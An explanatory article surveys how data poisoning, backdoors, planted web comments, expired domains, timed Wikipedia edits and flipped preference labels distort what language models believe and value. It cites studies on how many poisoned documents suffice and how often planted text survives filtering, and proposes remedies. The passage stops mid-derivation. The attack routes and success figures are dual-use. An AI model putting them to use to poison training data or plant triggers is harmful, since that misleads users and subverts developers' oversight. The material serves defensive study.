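# How polluted data and manipulated inputs distort what language models conclude and value

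## Where data enters a language model and what pollution means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A chatbot's answers depend on the pages its model learned from, the examples developers later used to turn the model into an assistant, the documents a search tool fetches, and the notes the chatbot writes before it answers. Data pollution is false, slanted or planted material in any of these texts, whether deliberate or accidental. Polluted text can change what a model treats as true and sometimes what it treats as better or worse. The second kind of change is harder to notice.

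### From web page to answer

Most developers keep their training text private, so one of the best-documented examples of how data enters a language model is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and code for every stage of the model's development.

Data collection starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. The Olmo team took 104 such snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive, with nothing newer than the end of 2024. A second program then extracted the text from the page code. This removes most of the layout, so it may be hard to distinguish a reader's comment or a seller's blurb from the article beside it.

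The next step is filtering, which uses rules and trained classifiers to select the text that stays. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated passages, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing copies and near-copies reduced the number to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then gave every page a quality score. Its training examples of high-quality text were chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations posted on Reddit, with a sample of general web text as the contrast. Low-scoring pages could be left out of the final mix, while the team repeated some of the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

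The rules test form, language and repetition, and the classifier measures how closely a page resembles its examples. No step in this sequence checks whether the page is true, so a fluent page with a wrong dosage can score as well as the same page with the right one.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the surviving text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make the real next token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. A false sentence shifts a great many weights by a tiny amount each, and these shifts are mixed in with the effects of all the other text, so the finished model has no list of facts from which someone could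 delete a false one.

The Olmo team followed this with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully. The team labelled more than half of this text as synthetic, including worked maths problems and samples of step-by-step reasoning. Other models wrote much of that synthetic text, so a mistake in one model can pass into the next without appearing on any web page.

After pretraining, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally have it attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Outsiders write much of the text used in post-training. Organisations typically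 gather example conversations through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and have trouble vetting them, which *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as an entry point for attackers.

Language models continue to take in text after training ends. In retrieval, a search tool fetches documents while the model is working on a question and adds them to its input as evidence. Many models, including one version of Olmo 3, also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A model generates each new word based on the earlier ones, so an error in the chain of thought can affect the answer.

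### Four layers

Pollution can affect four layers along this path: the trained weights, the retrieved evidence, the reasoning text, and the filters and judges around them.

Pollution in the weights lasts longest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that undoing it may mean training the model again from scratch. Outsiders can also cause this pollution, since anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of getting text into a pretraining set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts this with attacks on later stages, which need access to some part of the developer's own pipeline.

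For retrieved evidence, that contrast holds when the source is a company's private document store, which outsiders usually can't edit. But an assistant that searches the open web will read whatever ranks well, and someone can plant a page there without any access to the model. The page doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect should stop when it drops out of the search results. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST, traces a second hazard to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A fetched page can therefore carry a false claim or a command that the model then follows.

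The reasoning text includes the chain of thought, notes an assistant saves between conversations, and messages from other AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). An error in this text may disappear when the conversation ends, but if the assistant stores it, it reappears later as if already established.

The filters and judges are the least visible of the four. They include the quality classifier that sorts web pages, the scoring models that reward answers during post-training, and the models that check another model's answers before a user sees them. A polluted judge changes which text gets through and which answers are favored, without adding any text itself. Vassilev and colleagues add that a detection system may fail in the same places as the model it monitors, which seems especially likely when both were trained on the same web data.

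Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, instead use eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. They argue that the word "poisoning" is too vague on its own because what is poisoned may be training data, a saved memory or a benchmark. The four layers used here are coarser, but they separate cases by what someone would have to repair.

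### Pollution, poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning is pollution meant to change how a model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks on training and treat planted documents that a model reads at run time separately. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply it to retrieval collections and memories. The broader definition is more practical for tracing a claim from the web to an answer, because the same page can enter a training set and later turn up in a search.

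A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In text, the trigger can be a certain word, a sentence or even a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). The model behaves normally without the trigger, so a test that doesn't include it won't reveal the backdoor. Plenty of poisoning involves no backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider attackers who want a model to repeat a claim or recommend a product to anyone who asks, and others who want to make the model's answers worse.

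Accidental pollution, which involves no attacker, consists of honest errors, outdated pages, spam written to attract search engines, and one-sided coverage that reflects the leanings of the people who write about a subject. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, states that third-party data may be wrong "either unintentionally or through malicious intent" and that nobody can assume a web-scale collection is clean.

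The two are worth separating because they may behave differently in training. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that large models cope well with random errors, while a minuscule amount of text chosen to push in one direction can produce a specific mistake. A thousand scattered typing errors in dosages will tend to cancel out, unlike a thousand pages that give the same wrong dosage. Slanted coverage therefore fits poorly in the accidental group, because it pushes in one direction even though nobody planned it.

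Research on poisoning is older than today's language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated detection rules for computer worms. Later, researchers padded junk mail with words from legitimate messages, and a spam filter that learned from this mail began to block legitimate messages too. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, searched for damaging data systematically. They took a classifier that told two handwritten digits apart, with 100 training images, and computed an extra image designed to do as much harm as possible. In the runs they show, that single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors in *BadNets*, with a road-sign classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a special sticker.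 Meanwhile, training sets grew from thousands of curated examples to billions of crawled ones, far too many to check by hand. Much of the early work had assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data, and Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider really could. They found that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections, because the collections were lists of web addresses and some of the domains had expired and were for sale. Language models learn from crawled pages too, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work finding that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in one.

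### A changed belief and a changed value

Suppose an AI medical assistant has read a dosage for a heart drug that is ten times too high. When a nurse asks how much to give, the assistant recommends the overdose. Its answers still give the patient's safety as much weight as before, but they rely on a wrong number.

A second assistant has the correct dose, but its training has made the patient's safety count for less relative to something else, such as agreeing with a hurried user who has already suggested the higher dose. It recommends the same overdose.

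The first assistant has a changed belief and the second a changed value. Here, a belief is what a model treats as true, and a value is what it treats as better or worse, judging by its output. Both words are shorthand, and using them leaves open whether a program really believes or cares about anything.

The two faults call for different repairs. Giving the first assistant the correct dosage should improve its advice, but the second already had the correct dosage. The faults probably also differ in how much advice they affect, because a wrong number for one drug leaves the advice on other drugs intact, while a lower weight on patients' safety could affect any advice. The bad answer alone doesn't show which fault produced it, and for some numbers the two faults lead to exactly the same choice.

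False beliefs are not always easy to tell apart from distorted values. If a model has absorbed hundreds of pages which say that side effects are mostly imaginary, it has, strictly speaking, acquired false beliefs, but its advice to patients will look a lot like indifference.

### One false claim, layer by layer

A hypothetical example shows how the layers connect. A company sells a herbal sleep capsule that raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. Those people are a large market, so the company publishes web pages claiming the combination is safe.

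The crawler may never reach the pages, or the company's site may already be on a blocklist. Otherwise, the claim has a decent chance of getting into the training data. The text is fluent English and reads like a patient explanation, which is roughly what the quality classifier scores highly. Thirty shops have pasted the company's blurb into their listings, and deduplication reduces those copies to one or a few. Bloggers who believed the blurb have retold it in their own words, and their posts survive separately, so the company's deliberate pollution has also caused accidental pollution.

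In pretraining, the effect of the company's sentence depends on what else people have written about the topic. Blood thinners have a large and mostly sound literature, so the model may well learn that herbal products can interact with them. But the capsule is new and falls into a data void, a topic with very little reliable text, so the company's sentence has hardly any competition. Later, a contractor writing example answers for post-training looks up the capsule, finds one of the blog posts, and restates the claim in the calm tone of a helpful assistant.

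Or suppose the claim never reached the weights. A user on blood thinners asks about the capsule, and the search tool returns the company's page and two blog posts. The three documents agree because they all go back to one marketing department, but the text the model receives may not show that.

The chain of thought then opens with the claim that the capsule does not interact with blood thinners, and moves on to dose and timing. Even if every later step is sensible, the advice can still be dangerous. If the assistant keeps notes about its users, it may record the claim without its source. When the same user asks a month later how to prepare for an operation, the assistant starts from that note.

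A second model checks answers for medical errors before they go out, but it learned from much the same crawl or runs much the same search, so it approves the answer containing the false claim. During post-training, a similar judge may even have marked down a cautious answer as unhelpful. If the developer trains the next model on approved answers, the claim has another chance to enter the weights, this time without a web address that anyone could trace.

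All of this damages the model's beliefs, so a correct statement about the capsule could still correct the advice. Changing the model's values would take something broader, such as post-training examples that dismiss side effects for many kinds of products. An assistant trained on those examples might have accurate information about the capsule and bleeding but still leave out the warning.

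## How polluted text passes through crawlers and filters

Of the documents that the Olmo 3 team started with, fewer than one in twenty-five remained after the rule-based filters and the removal of copies. A false claim on any single web page therefore has poor odds of reaching a model. Graf and colleagues estimated these odds for reader comments, which let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

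P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page has a place for outside text. P(captured) is the chance that the added text remains after a program converts the page to plain text, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the page gets through every filter. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

### From a comment box to the training set

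The team found signs of a comment section on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot. To avoid harming users, they worked on saved copies of pages rather than posting on real sites. They replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words and ran the copies through the public tools behind Olmo 3.

The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 28.8% of the pages then passed the rule-based filters. The language filter passed 40.4% of the remaining pages. It keeps a page if a small classifier gives English a probability above 65% and the text contains at least two very common English words. Common Crawl covers many languages, so this filter removes many pages for reasons unrelated to the comments. Finally, one classifier labels the page's topic and another scores its quality, with a different cut-off for each topic. Of the pages that reached this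 step, 47.1% passed.

Multiplying the three filter rates gives 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The team also ran a deduplication step, but it didn't change the result because it compares whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment are still different documents.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left per million crawled |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
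| Extractor keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The full estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, which is best read as the chance that one attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting the roughly 250 documents needed for a backdoor into the training data would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages. A program that posts comments automatically could easily attempt that many, though it would be a lot for a person.

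For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the text collection used to train Olmo 3. The comparison is rough because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of the finished collection. Filtering shrinks the total, so 1,300 surviving pages would be more than 0.13% of what is left. But the 3.4% includes every page with comments, and in a larger count by the same team, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%, if they pass the later steps at the same rate.

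The filters seem to react mostly to the page around the comment. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. The team also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival. One page scored nearly 300 times the quality cut-off for its topic even though it carried a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

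All these rates come from one open pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl other pages and filter them differently, and few publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. The simulation also leaves out spam protection that runs on a website's own server, because it can't be detected from a saved page. The estimate shows that the route is plausible for a pipeline like Olmo's, but the figure could easily be several times too high or too low for another pipeline.

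### Why advertisements fail and rewritten claims survive

Advertisements don't work as a way to get text into Common Crawl, even though ad networks insert them on many pages automatically and site owners usually don't approve each one. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and an ad slot in that code is normally an empty container that fills only when a browser opens the page. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million ad slots and found no text advertisements.

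They then opened 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that runs the code as a browser would. Most ad slots now filled, but about 76% of them held a separate embedded page, which browser security rules keep apart from the text of the host page. Another 5.6% added readable text, all of it Google's suggested links and stray bits of code rather than text from advertisers. The study covered only ads that networks place automatically, so it doesn't rule out advertising that gets through in sponsored articles, which publishers post as ordinary text.

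After filtering, some developers use a language model to rewrite messy pages as cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this step on polluted pages by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Of 300 pages planted with a claim that one company or product is better than a rival, 65.3% still contained the claim after rewriting. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of rewritten pages. When the planted text was a harmful answer with a trigger, the answer survived in 70% of cases and the trigger in 6.7%.

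Rewriting thus defends fairly well against backdoors that need an exact string of characters, but poorly against ordinary false sentences. It may even make a false sentence harder to spot, because a paraphrase in encyclopaedia style removes the spelling mistakes and exclamation marks that would have given a careful reader some reason for doubt.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Anyone who uses comments to pollute training data has to post many of them, because they can't know which pages a developer will use. Carlini and colleagues had earlier studied two cases in which an outsider could know this in advance.

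One way to poison an image collection is to buy expired domains that it still lists. Each user downloads the images separately, so the new owner of a domain decides what later users receive from it. To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server answered every request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. They also searched two of the collections for signs that someone else had used this method and found none.

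The other case was Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit that is live when the site is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so edits could be timed to it. Carlini and colleagues used past edits and the time editors took to reverse them to estimate that well-timed changes could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The figure for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected blocks and limits on rapid editing to keep any real attack far below these figures. The higher figures are still worrying for smaller languages, because models often depend more heavily on Wikipedia in those languages and there is less other text to outweigh a false claim.

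For the image collections, the researchers proposed publishing a cryptographic hash with each address. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes at all. Six collections adopted the idea. Checking the hashes keeps out images swapped in by a new domain owner, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

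### How quality filters favour a style

Filters can distort a training set even when nobody has planted anything, because they also decide which sound text disappears.

A quality classifier learns from two piles of text, a small one that the developer considers good and a large one from the ordinary web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe what its score then measures. If p_good(x) is the probability of finding a document x in the good pile and p_web(x) the probability of finding it in the web pile, an ideal classifier gives the score

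s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

A document scores highly if it is typical of the good examples and unusual on the web, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction. In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, small models trained on the selected text generally did better on a test of school science questions. But the researchers conclude that "quality" here is close to similarity of style or subject. The formula doesn't include accuracy, which affects the score only if accurate pages happen to be written differently from inaccurate ones.

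In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether a quality filter favors news from factually reliable outlets. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of high-quality text. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a record of factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups.

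They also scored 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to get higher scores. Each effect was small (a doubling of local home values was associated with one extra percentage point), and the features of schools and their areas together explained about 14% of the variation. An article's subject had more influence. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and writing in the first or second person lowered a score by about 5 points.

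In a case like the herbal capsule, the filter could remove a patient's warning and keep the company's false claim. A patient who writes on a forum "I took this with my blood thinner and ended up in hospital" is using the personal style that lowers the score, while the company's impersonal explanation is closer to what the filter lets through.

Newer classifiers often learn from labels written by a language model. Developers ask a large model to rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, because rating billions of pages with the large model would cost too much. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten pages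 higher average scores. At the usual cut-off of 3, 5% to 7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier.

Part of the problem comes from the large model's labels, which are used to train the small classifier. Three people rated each of 100 pages by the same criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages. But if the large model overrates the educational value of pages with an encyclopaedic tone, the classifier learns the same error and applies it to the whole crawl.

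A filter can even concentrate pollution. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, examines benchmark questions that have leaked into training data, where they inflate a model's test scores. It reports that one widely used quality classifier ranked these questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make a leaked question about 20 times more common in training. The classifier built for Gaperon had no such effect, so the choice of training examples for the filter seems to matter a great deal.

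### What toxicity filters remove

Developers also try to remove hateful and sexual text, and the crudest tool for this is a list of forbidden words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined the list used for C4, a collection of web text. People had originally compiled it to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. C4's developers removed every page that contained a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual, and the rest included pages about medicine, science and law. They estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. They inferred the variety of English from a statistical model of tweets, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but this uncertainty can't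 easily explain such a large gap.

Later, more sophisticated filters show much the same pattern. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia among their examples of good text, so including formal reference text in those examples doesn't always lead to this bias.

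Deas and colleagues also had native speakers read a sample of the texts that remained in the filtered C4 and contained features of African American Language. The readers judged that 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts that had adapted features of the language. A model trained on this data therefore gets fewer and worse examples of the language.

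*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters they described. The filters reduced harmful text but made vulnerable groups more underrepresented. A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four pretraining filters with three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The comparison used sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The guardrails also tended to flag sentences about transgender people more often.

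The comparison leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these rates show which tools react to which groups but not how much of all the text about a group is removed. Much of the problem among the filters also comes from the word list, which flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a trained toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and wanted to keep 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. This result suggests that the tools remove a lot of text that a reader would have kept, although two people can't settle what counts as harmful and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the tools disagreed.

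Removing good text can make a model less fluent in someone's dialect, and it can also give false text more influence. If a word list deletes pages about sexual health, for example, it helps create a data void by leaving fewer accurate pages to outweigh a false one on the same subject.

The effect of filters on a model's politics is harder to determine. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports about three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, averaged across several training sets. But those counts don't separate the effect of the filters from the leanings of the people who write on the web, so a developer can't use them to determine whether a different filter would change the ratio.

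### Polluted preference labels

The scoring models that reward answers in post-training, called reward models, do for behaviour what a quality classifier does for web pages. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. The usual method assumes that if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

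Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If enough labels are wrong in the same direction, the reward model learns to score the wrong kind of answer highly, and the assistant then learns to produce it.

A wrong label does more damage than a missing one. Let z be the model's current score for the better answer minus its score for the worse one. A correct label raises z with a strength of 1 / (1 + e^z), which is close to zero once the model has learned the pair. A flipped label lowers z with a strength of 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is then close to one. Flipped labels therefore have the strongest effect on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

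The two strengths always add up to one, so if the scores depend linearly on the model's weights, swapping a label changes the total push by the same amount at any point in training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this property to analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the pairs without a separate reward model. Real language models aren't linear, so the result is only a guide to how they behave.

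Research on deliberate tampering with these labels goes back at least to Rando and Tramèr in 2023. According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), they altered human feedback so that the model behaved harmfully when a particular word appeared. *GREAT* (2025) puts the share of polluted data in this and similar studies at 1–5%. *SAFER* (2025) cites two later studies with lower figures. In one, polluting 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO. The other manipulated models by flipping a carefully chosen 0.3% of the labels.

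Attackers who can only add new pairs seem to have a harder job. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical result that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. These figures are hard to compare because the studies had different goals, and a backdoor that needs a trigger is a smaller change than a shift in all of the model's behavior.

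Preference labels also go wrong without an attacker. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists annotation errors and limited expert involvement among the causes. If the people comparing answers about the herbal capsule know nothing about blood thinners, they may well prefer the confident answer that calls it safe to the cautious one that recommends asking a pharmacist. If they do the same for hundreds of other medical questions, their mistakes won't cancel out, and the reward model will learn to favor confidence over caution. That is a change in values, so correcting the facts about the capsule won't undo it. The paper proposes a version of DPO meant to tolerate a limited number of flipped labels, whether random or deliberate, but a slant shared by most annotators could well exceed that limit.

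Even with clean labels, a reward model can inherit biases from the pretrained language model it is normally built on, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). The researchers had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as a possible response to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differed systematically in the values these words expressed. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. Slanted pretraining text can therefore affect an assistant both through its own weights and through the reward model used to train it.

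### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers prepare web text. They haven't tested any of them.

The most direct remedy is comment-aware extraction. Current tools merge an article and its comments into one document, and the filters then assess the document as a whole, so a bad comment can pass because the article is good. An extractor that detected comment sections could delete them or send them through separate, stricter filters. Deleting them all would be simple and would close this route, but it would also discard a lot of informal writing and useful corrections from readers, including the patient's warning about the capsule. Separate filters would avoid that loss, but they would need better standards than resemblance to an encyclopaedia to avoid repeating the problems of the existing filters.

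Provenance weighting would give less influence to text from pages where anyone can post without an account. It depends on knowing where the text came from, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of pretraining data as often "complex, layered, and opaque". Weighting could also miss the capsule company's claim. Once a blogger has repeated it in an article, the page looks like any other blog post, and its address doesn't connect it to the company. Low weights for open sites could also be unfair, because they could further reduce the share of text from communities whose text existing filters already reduce. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often their word lists flag text about different groups, and the same check would make sense for provenance weights.

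The third idea is to compare snapshots of the same page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. This would give developers a reason to examine a sudden wave of similar comments across unrelated sites. Most new comments are harmless, so the comparison can only flag text for closer inspection. It would also miss any planted comment already in the earliest snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a related delay for Wikipedia, which would hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This works because people check Wikipedia's recent changes. Most sites in Common Crawl have nobody doing this, so waiting longer won't remove false comments from them.

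## How much polluted text it takes to shift a model

Filters remove most planted text, but someone who posts enough comments could still get a few hundred documents into a training set of billions. Researchers measure polluted text either as a count of documents or tokens, or as a poison rate, which is its share of all training text. The difference becomes important as training sets grow, because a poison rate of 0.001% then amounts to more text, while a count of 250 documents stays the same.

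### 250 documents at every size tested

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would need to supply 5.9 billion tokens to poison a model trained on as much text as Olmo 3, so large models looked fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500, placed at random positions in each training set. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

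The backdoor was meant to make these models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the output. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

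The 250 polluted documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this hardly changed the effect of the polluted documents.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, so the team suspects a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a finished assistant to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.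 Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.

The result has a fairly narrow scope. The longest training run used less than a twentieth of the text that Olmo 3 processed, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that getting a model to produce gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as when and how to leak data.

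Generalizing from gibberish to values is an even larger step. The model only had to learn to link a phrase that appears nowhere else to gibberish, which takes no skill to produce. A value such as concern for patients' safety affects far more answers, and a lot of clean text bears on them. Changing it would mean changing what the model does without a trigger, in situations where it has already learned to do something else. The experiments didn't measure any such change, so the figure of 250 can't be applied to values.

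### Brand preferences and medical errors

Graf and colleagues tested planted claims that work without a trigger. They chose three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote 60 short questions and answers about each pair, all favouring the same company on grounds such as safety, comfort or cost. They put 40 of the 60 into the training data, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing. The test compared the probability a model gave to an answer praising the favoured company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

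The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to this score. The last column gives the shift that remained after the team trained the models on clean example conversations (instruction tuning).

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
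| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the base models shifted by about 19 to 21 points regardless of size. Instruction tuning then removed much of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test items per pair of companies, a difference of one or two points is too small to be reliable, so the largest models may have ended up no more biased than clean ones. Planted text without question-and-answer labels, the format most like an ordinary comment, shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points but had no measurable effect after tuning.

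This is reassuring about planted product claims, though the largest model tested is very small by commercial standards. Tuning may also have hidden the preference rather than erased it. The test can't distinguish the two, because it only measures which of two sentences is more probable.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public training set, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to NYU Langone, the team's hospital, one example they explored was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

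The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to test medical models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of clinical use, concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main sign that a model is safe. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as those between drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of harmful content. The method's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 85.7%. Together, the two figures imply that about one warning in five was false.

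A misinformation rate of 0.001% is a share of the whole collection, so the rate within a single topic can be much higher. If a narrow medical topic makes up 0.01% of the text, and all the misinformation is about that topic, one in ten tokens on the topic is false.

### What smooth theory predicts

Calculus gives a first estimate of how far a small amount of pollution moves a model. Let θ be the list of all the model's parameters and ε the poison rate. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average prediction error, or loss, on the mixture:

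L_ε(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

Without poison, training ends at θ(0), the lowest point of the clean loss, where its slope is zero. Adding a little poison tilts the surface, and the lowest point moves. Close to θ(0), the slope of the mixed loss is approximately

H (θ − θ(0)) + εg

At the new lowest point, θ(ε), this slope must be zero as well. Solving for the difference gives

θ(ε) − θ(0) ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

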